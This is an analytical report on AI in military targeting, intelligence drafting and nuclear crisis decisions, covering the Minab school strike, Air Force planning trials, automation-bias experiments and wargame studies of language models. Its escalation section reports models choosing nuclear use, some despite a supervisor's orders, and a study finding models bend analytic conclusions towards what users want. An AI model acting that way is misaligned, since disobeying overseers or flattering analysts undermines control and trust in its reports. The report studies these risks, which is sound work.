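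The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published by the anti-war outlet Antiwar.com, accordingly says that the US intentionally targeted a school building. The mission found that the Americans aimed at the building without properly checking what it was. It did not find that they knew children were inside, as the article's wording could suggest. Civil society organisations that the mission considered credible thought that verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence, were the most likely explanation. The mission agrees with the Pentagon's leaked inquiry on this point, although it judges the failure more severely.

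The mission considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target more than negligence. It found that the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Awareness is the hardest part to prove from outside. The mission had satellite images, videos and weapons analysis, but no known access to Centcom's files, and Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times without a reply. If CNN's sources are right, commanders ignored warnings about old intelligence, which would support the finding, particularly if a warning named the site.

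The mission also worked without access to Iran. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that its report drew on 75 documents from the Iranian government and interviews with 73 witnesses, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Those numbers cover the whole report, including the protests, so the number of witnesses to the strike must be smaller. She said that the findings captured only part of the violations and that further investigation was needed. These limits hardly affect the conclusion that an American missile hit a working school, because the images and the weapon support it independently.

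An early version of Reuters' article, carried by The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, gave a different cause. It reported that the mission had found the US relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Reuters' fuller version omits this, and no other account of the strike supports it. If it were true, the US would have had a recent reason to attack the building, and an old label would explain much less.

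The Trump administration rejected the report without answering its findings on target verification. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's work and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said the United States had withdrawn from the council and gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

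The Pentagon could answer much of this by publishing its inquiry, though that might still leave gaps. DIA analysts would almost always review all the available intelligence after a notable strike to establish what happened, but CNN reported that nobody had ordered such a review of Minab by early July. One of its sources said the review could not take place alongside the independent inquiry. Another said Centcom had locked down the investigation and blocked others from looking into it, which would also have kept its lessons from commanders still choosing targets in Iran.

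## Whether AI and its human reviewers reduce targeting and analytic errors

The Minab strike was one error among more than 13,000 targets, so it cannot show how often the process fails. To measure that, the Pentagon would have to count the wrong targets that staffs produce with and without AI, and it has published neither number. Outsiders have to rely on Air Force exercises, officials' claims about speed, journalists' accounts of the war in Gaza, and experiments in which volunteers take advice from a machine. This evidence is strong on speed but much weaker on accuracy, and most of it concerns tasks that are easier to score than deciding whether a building is still a naval facility.

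### Battle plans in Las Vegas

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers built planning tools in a couple of weeks, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of staff working by hand. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than humans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

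In DASH 2, the tools had to match weapons to already identified targets. Staff working by hand produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who gave reporters these figures, added that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, nonetheless put the software's accuracy on par with that of humans. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would apparently have raised this above 90%. Claude and Henley may both be right, since the human staff probably made bad plans too.

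The best public evidence that AI can make fewer mistakes than people comes from the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human staff's plans. The tools took less than a minute, while human staff typically took around 19 minutes.

This comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Seven teams took part, and Breaking Defense wrote only that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. Henley, who works for an Air Force public affairs office, does not give the number of plans or explain who judged them. Weather was not fully simulated. The organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand, so DASH 3 was a poor test for the kind of mistake Claude had described after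 DASH 2. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, whereas TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* had reported some in the earlier tests.

A more basic limitation is that this kind of planning starts after target development. A tool that scores 97% could choose an excellent missile and flight path to attack the clinic in the hypothetical port town, because its task doesn't include checking whether the building is really a guardhouse.

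Fast planning also creates work for reviewers. In DASH 2, two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to review one supplier's output. In practice, staff would look only at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so they could not catch mistakes in the rest. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them that way is sensible if staff have time to finish them.

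### Speed figures from Maven and the Iran war

Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Chatham House reports that Adm. Cooper said during the Iran war that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

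These figures measure effort rather than accuracy. Many of the 2,000 people in the old cell presumably passed data from one system to another, which software does faster and probably with fewer errors. But if some of them also reviewed the targets, the corps lost those checks.

The White House count of 13,000 targets includes more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. According to Klare, the White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, which would mean an error rate of zero. The Minab school alone disproves that claim. The New York Times and others reported visible destruction at civilian facilities, but outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from such reports, because a damaged shop may have stood next to a lawful target and a misidentified building may look like any other ruin.

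### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army used target-recommendation systems on a large scale in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites, while Lavender helps to find suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published accounts of Lavender from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the army had checked a sample of the system's results and found about 90% of them correct. They also said that early in the war a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

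If the officers are right, about one in ten of the people Lavender marked did not belong to an armed group. A 20-second check that the target was male would have caught very few of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. In a statement quoted by Chatham House, it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Kahn and colleagues partly support the army's account. In a footnote based on a Washington Post investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

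One newspaper article is weak evidence for rejecting the officers' testimony, and nobody outside the army can inspect the records. But the footnote matters whichever account is right, because if a system scores people by how likely they are to be militants, a commander who accepts lower scores gets more names and more mistakes. Part of the error rate then depends on the commander's decision, and better software would not necessarily reduce that part.

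### AI-drafted intelligence

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to its deputy director, Michael Ellis. In April 2026 he said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it, though it ends by saying only that this may be the first such report. Neither article gives accuracy figures.

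Ellis also wants the software to compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. This could catch missing source descriptions that a bored human reviewer might overlook. But if the same model writes and checks the draft, it may miss the same fact both times.

Public tests give some idea of where such drafts could go wrong. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that the models it tested summarised groups of documents well but struggled with in-depth reasoning. One model merged two people because their names were similar. In a target folder, that mistake could attach one man's phone calls to another man's address. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the general finding is mostly of historical interest, but an agency should still test a new model for this mistake.

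A newer problem is that models can change their conclusions under pressure. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with known right conclusions. It compared each model's answer under neutral conditions with its answer when pushed towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the easiest to sway. An agency that chooses a model by benchmark score alone may therefore get one that tells its users what they want to hear.

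The test used artificial data rather than intelligence reports, but analysts work under similar pressure. An officer who asks for evidence that the port-town compound is military is pushing the model towards that conclusion. Its answer might emphasise the lorries and leave out the separate gate to the street, even if it would have included the gate for someone who asked what the compound was for.

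Sourcing is easier to check. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions that a language model may cite a nonexistent article and attribute it to a real author or journal. A classified system can prevent much of this by linking every sentence to a stored report, but the analyst still has to open the report to check whether it supports the sentence.

The directive on analytic standards requires "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80%. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to test whether a model uses such words properly. One is to compare its usage with surveys of how people understand the words. The other is to change the statistical evidence in the prompt and check whether the model's wording changes to match. For an intelligence agency, the most useful test would be to count how many of the judgements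 that a model called "likely" turned out to be true. If only 40% did, policymakers who followed the directive's definition would have been too confident. The CIA has not published such a count for its AI-drafted work.

### Experiments on the reviewers

The agencies' usual answer to all these errors is that a person will review the output. Automation bias can defeat that review, because a reviewer may follow wrong advice or may fail to act when the system raises no alert. The second failure is closer to what the Los Angeles Times' sources described at Centcom, where some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

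Reviewers can rely too much on automated systems, but they can also reject good advice from them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Armed forces have made both mistakes. In 2003 faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the Patriot units' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

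To study when people rely on such advice, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy, judging by features such as its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They also varied how they described the adviser, telling some participants that it had been tested extensively and others that testing was still going on.

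In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are only a few percentage points. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and the study is better evidence about reliance than about errors.

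In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, now working with Samotin, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and this time they counted errors. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When they received AI advice in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9%. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for skill, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

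This is encouraging for anyone who relies on officers to supervise AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Relying on that description is sensible if the Pentagon tests its tools honestly, but it would be a weakness if a programme manager had shortened the tests to move up in Hegseth's monthly ranking and still described the tool as tested.

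Military training may not explain the whole gap. The civilians took part in 2022, when AI was less familiar, and the adjustment does not remove every effect of the three-year difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. They were students looking at a picture of an aircraft, and no missile launch depended on their answers. The design also could not measure failures to act when the machine raises no alarm.

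Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, and treat this as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher experiment that produced much worse results. It tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided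 whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's advice was random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. In those cases, accuracy in the laboratory fell to 54%, from 72% for first answers overall. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, and even a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds in 65% of cases.

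Participants took the task seriously. They were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way around. But Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to imitate how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests with trained military staff.

The participants also had nothing to check, because the symbol was gone however long they looked at the image. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an officer who has only the software's label for a building, but not of one who also has last week's photograph.

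The West Point cadets may have done so much better partly because they had something to check, although the people and the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Horowitz and Kahn's survey is consistent with this explanation, since participants were three or four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, when they could see less of the aircraft.

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own field. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned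 whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. But people may find it easier to doubt a robot's moral advice than a set of coordinates, and they may not notice how much a recommendation has influenced them.

More accurate software could make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has accepted 500 correct recommendations has little reason to check the evidence for the next one. A more accurate version of Maven is still worth buying, but the Pentagon should not assume that its staff will keep catching the same share of the remaining errors.

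### Time, independent information and the power to refuse

Reviewers need enough time to look at the file on each target. With an average of 340 targets a day in the Iran war, ten people working 12-hour shifts would have had about 21 minutes for each. Centcom's civilian harm mitigation team had been reduced to one person, who would have had about two minutes per target. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

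More time helps only if the reviewer has independent evidence that could contradict the machine. For the port-town clinic, this might be a recent image, a public map or a call to someone who knows the town. A second analyst or AI model that reads the same entry in the targeting database adds little independent evidence. Both will find the clinic listed as a "guardhouse", and their agreement may make the commander more confident in a mistake.

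Designers sometimes try to make reviewers think harder. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the AI's advice, or giving advice only on request. Such methods reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook's experiments, participants gave an answer before they heard from a robot, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed.

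Prompts meant to make reviewers think more carefully can make them less accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people checking AI output for office work. After statistical adjustment, people prompted about assumptions were the least accurate, below a group that received no prompt. People who received "what if" prompts did best. Office work is very different from targeting, but the Pentagon should test any compulsory question about the software's assumptions before adding it to Maven.

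Finally, a reviewer who finds an error must be able to stop the strike or persuade somebody who can. In the experiments on aircraft and drones, participants could reject the advice without penalty. An officer at a headquarters may have to tell a superior, while the crews are waiting, that a target on the first day's list is doubtful. None of these experiments tested that kind of pressure. Kahn and colleagues add that a command can cause errors even if no individual is biased, by ordering staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

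Vetting agencies and civilian harm teams can only warn a commander, so a warning that the commander ignores should not count as a caught error.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula connects the accuracy of the machine with the quality of the review:

**Wrong strikes = targets × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)**

The error rate is the share of proposed targets that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Maven, Lavender or any real staff.

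| Targets | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 3.5 |

Suppose a staff prepares a list of 100 targets by hand, one of them is wrong, and reviewers have an 80% chance of catching it. The staff can expect one wrong strike for every five such lists. With AI it prepares 1,000 targets at the same error rate, so ten are wrong. Reviewers who still catch 80% of the errors let two wrong strikes through, but if they are rushed and catch only 30%, they let seven through.

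The last row is for the case where the software halves the error rate but reviewers trust it too much. There are 3.5 wrong strikes in this case, more than the two that remain when careful reviewers check the worse software. An advocate of AI could accurately quote this row to say that the software makes half as many mistakes, and a critic could quote it to say that more mistakes get past the reviewers.

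To keep wrong strikes at 0.2 while preparing ten times as many targets, the staff would have to cut the error rate to 0.1% or catch 98% of the errors. Software might reach 0.1% on some tasks, but reviewers are unlikely to catch 98% of the errors if they have two minutes for each target.

The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that six of the ten wrong targets come from stale database entries, like the clinic still listed as a guardhouse. In the other four, the software misread an image or mixed up two addresses. A diligent reviewer compares each proposal with the database and catches 80% of the software's mistakes, or 3.2 out of four, but none of the stale entries, because the proposal and the database agree. The reviewer therefore catches only 32% of all errors, which leaves about seven wrong strikes.

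Adding a second reviewer who uses the same database reduces the number of remaining errors from 6.8 to about 6.2. If the second reviewer instead has a recent image of each site and catches half of the remaining errors, 3.4 are left. If every wrong target came from an outdated database entry, as seems to have happened at Minab, reviewers who relied on the database would catch almost none of the errors, no matter how many reviewers there were.

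The formula leaves out the harm of rejecting good targets. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 targets would prevent every wrong strike but would also block strikes on 990 lawful targets, including missiles that might kill the forces' own soldiers. The Pentagon could measure both kinds of mistake by planting known errors in test folders, as airport security services hide fake weapons in luggage to test their screeners. It could then count the errors reviewers catch and the good targets they reject, and compare the results of staff working with and without Maven.

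## Whether faster intelligence raises the risk of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the scope or violence of a conflict, whether intended or not. Strikes on correct targets can cause it as well as mistaken strikes, so accurate targeting alone does not prevent it. Whether faster intelligence makes a side safer, as its supporters assume, depends on how that side uses the time it gains and on what the enemy fears it will do.

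### How speed could widen a war

The most obvious danger of faster intelligence is that leaders will have less time to question a warning, though they can have more when the time of impact is fixed. Suppose enemy missiles will land in 30 minutes. Assessing the warning takes ten minutes and carrying out an order takes five, so the leader has 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has 23, provided the advisers don't expect an answer as soon as the assessment arrives. A conventional war usually has no fixed moment of impact. A commander whose staff can strike within two minutes may feel obliged to do so, because the enemy's staff may be just as fast.

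A false alarm is dangerous if someone acts on it before checking it. Surprise attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the system is very good. If a country could expect one attack every thousand years, a warning system that never missed an attack but raised a false alarm once every ten years would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. If AI halved the false alarms, 50 of every 51 alarms would still be false, so human checking would be almost as necessary as before.

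A wrong strike can provoke retaliation. If a missile hits the clinic in the hypothetical port town, the enemy government has a reason to hit back, and its public may demand it. Governments don't always retaliate. When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China protested but did not respond with force. But that was one mistake, and a campaign that makes several a day gives the other side many more occasions to retaliate.

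Accurate intelligence can also frighten an enemy into shooting first, even when neither side wants a war. A missile launcher that drives off after twenty minutes is fairly safe from a staff that needs an hour to find it. If software helps the staff find it in five minutes, the launcher's owner may decide to fire the missiles before they are destroyed. The risk is greatest if the launcher can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads, because the owner can't tell which the attacker is trying to destroy.

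Finally, a longer target list makes a larger opening attack possible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If staff could have prepared only 100, the president would have had to consider a smaller or later attack. Aircraft and munitions also limit the size of an attack, so the longer list mattered only if the number of prepared targets would otherwise have been the tightest limit.

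### How better intelligence could calm a crisis

The opposite argument is that faster intelligence can lower the risk of escalation by reducing the fear of a surprise attack. A government that can see the enemy's missiles are still in their bases can wait. If it sees them leave a day before they could be used, it has a day to call the other government.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that early-warning systems are already semi-automated. AI could improve how they process, verify and present information about a possible launch. Better verification would probably be the most valuable of these improvements. A program that compared a satellite alarm with radar data within seconds might expose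 a false alarm before it reached the president.

However, intelligence that reassures one country may alarm the other. Images that show launchers in their bases also show where to bomb them, and the launchers' owner cannot tell how the other country will use the images. The calming effect should therefore be most reliable for tools that only check whether an alarm is real, and least reliable for tools that find launchers and pass their coordinates to a system like Maven.

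### States run by language models in 2024

Researchers cannot rerun a real war at a different speed to see whether it escalates, so they have studied how language models make decisions for imaginary states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight such states, with the same model deciding for all of them. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, one per day. On every turn, the model wrote down its private reasoning for each state and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from disarmament to a nuclear attack. The prompts did not reveal that this was a simulation. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training, all of which are now old.

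Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All the models escalated at the start, even when the simulation began without conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score per state rose from about 10 to 26. It used nuclear weapons in 0.2% of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use them in any scenario. The version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions.

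Most of the increases between the first and last turn were not statistically significant, and Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. More worryingly, they found that scores in some runs jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders.

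These simulations had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked directly for a decision or first had the model simulate a discussion among the players. The simulated players hardly engaged with each other. Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", though later writers sometimes cite this work as proof that models are more aggressive than people.

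A simulated Taiwan Strait crisis in December 2024 had the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct*, a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes how the human team kept raising the stakes to signal that it would confront China, while the AI made defensive moves aimed at limiting the confrontation. This was a single exercise, and the institute still had concerns about the AI's reliability.

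### Simulated nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and notified only the side that had chosen the original.

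At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

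GPT-5.2's games are the most relevant evidence on time pressure. When there was no deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other two models. When the scenario set a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe without a deadline may be dangerous under one.

But a deadline in these games was a turn after which the losing side had lost for good, and it did not give the models less time to reason. The result is therefore better evidence about leaders who think their chances are running out than about leaders who have too few minutes to check a warning. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different stories that came with them.

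Later attempts have not fully reproduced his results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. In the first game, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson because they had read Rivera and Payne.

In the largest of the new tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

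Payne's 95% and this 2% are closer than they look. Payne counts every game in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and his games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the models and from the design of Payne's games, which the models could win and in which their opponent could retaliate.

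*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a test's design can affect its results. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of the runs under every condition. When Jensen and colleagues tested the same model, it almost never recommended nuclear use.

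Touchent also found that language had a large effect. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37% of runs. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

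### From simulated leaders to real analysts

Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. A decision-support system might summarise intercepts or rank options, and the officer who reads its output has other information and answers to a superior. That officer may correct bad advice or follow it because of automation bias, and a game without people cannot measure which is more likely.

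The study by Jensen and colleagues comes closest to real staff work, because planners give leaders several courses of action to compare. But the models answered a single multiple-choice question and could not ask for more information. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it 19% of the time. The researchers also have no human experts' answers to the same scenarios, so nobody can say whether 8% or 22% is more than a human staff would recommend.

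The experiments are more useful as a warning against relying on a single answer. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks once gets one answer with a plausible explanation and does not see how much the answers vary between runs.

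The models' answers also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers on behalf of North Korea and 10% of those on behalf of the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may reflect real differences in policy. But an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's next move might overestimate the threat, and a leader who received that analysis might prepare for an attack that nobody had planned.

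A direct test would put officers through the same simulated crisis, giving only half of them AI summaries and varying the time allowed. Researchers could plant a false warning and record who questioned it. Jensen and colleagues call for human answers to their scenarios and for studies of people working with the models.

### Iran, and false alarms in the Cold War

It is hard to tell from the war with Iran whether faster intelligence raises the risk of escalation. The opening attack was fast and very large, and the conflict later spread to shipping. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that attacks have repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz. But American planners feared such attacks before the war, and Iran might also have closed the strait in response to a slower campaign. A researcher would need evidence of what Iran's leaders believed in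 the first hours, and what they would have done after a smaller attack, to show that the pace was responsible. Chatham House's comment on AI in the war discusses wrong targets rather than the war's spread.

A 1983 false alarm is evidence of what human judgment can add. On 26 September that year, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts how the duty officer, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the attack as confirmed because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

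Petrov's superiors would still have had to order a retaliatory strike, so Arab News overstates his role when it writes that his decision prevented one. But Petrov later said that nobody above him would have contradicted his report, so the checks after his may have been weaker than they looked.

In 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, and these had detected nothing. In both cases, people had other evidence to check the alarm against and enough time to check it.

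These stories can make people look more reliable than they are. Payne notes that we can observe only nuclear crises that ended without nuclear use. Petrov also had reason to distrust his system. If a modern system had been right for twenty years and reported 98% confidence, an officer in his position might find it much harder to dismiss the warning.

### What promises of human control leave out

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. Biden and Xi agreed on a statement of this kind in Lima in November 2024, but Russia did not join it, according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info.

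In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a report by the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru that should be treated with caution. The same report, citing the South China Morning Post, said the United States, Russia and China were discussing an agreement on human control before their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

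In their declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but gave no date, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. AI does not appear to have been among the declaration's main commitments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February.

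Most of these promises concern the decision to launch. A president who personally orders a strike keeps such a promise, even if the order responds to a false alarm that software detected, assessed and summarised. The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI launch decisions has the same limit. Petrov's job was to assess a warning, and a rule about who gives the order would not have required a human to do that job.

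In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden's 2024 framework contained similar language, but Trump has apparently rescinded that framework. "Informing" ought to cover early warning. But an officer who only forwards an AI-written summary is also involved, so the promise does not ensure that anyone checks the data.

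A government may even see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible if an automated system backs them, because the other side cannot count on a person to hesitate. A state that wanted this effect would have to deny its officers the kind of discretion Petrov had.

Pravda.Ru describes a safeguard that would separate launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centres only through one-way connections, with human operators in between. This could stop a model from sending an order to a missile, but a false assessment would still reach leaders, because it travels in the permitted direction. An early-warning rule would have to require confirmation from a second, independent sensor and require that leaders be told which parts of an assessment came from AI.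 It would also have to authorise the duty officer to report an alarm as unconfirmed.

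## Whether the checks work in practice

Requiring staff to confirm an alarm, or to compare a building with a recent image, does little unless someone checks that they do it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Pentagon published on 14 October 2026, is the best public evidence on whether anyone checks. A Senate committee requested the audit in its report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025.

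### Ten projects out of 378

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts: the five armed services, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. They made up fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon's AI office knew of by February 2026, and the office thought the real number was probably higher.

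Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the tool in the field. A team that tests a tool properly should find some, so the four teams that had identified none may be more worrying. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage.

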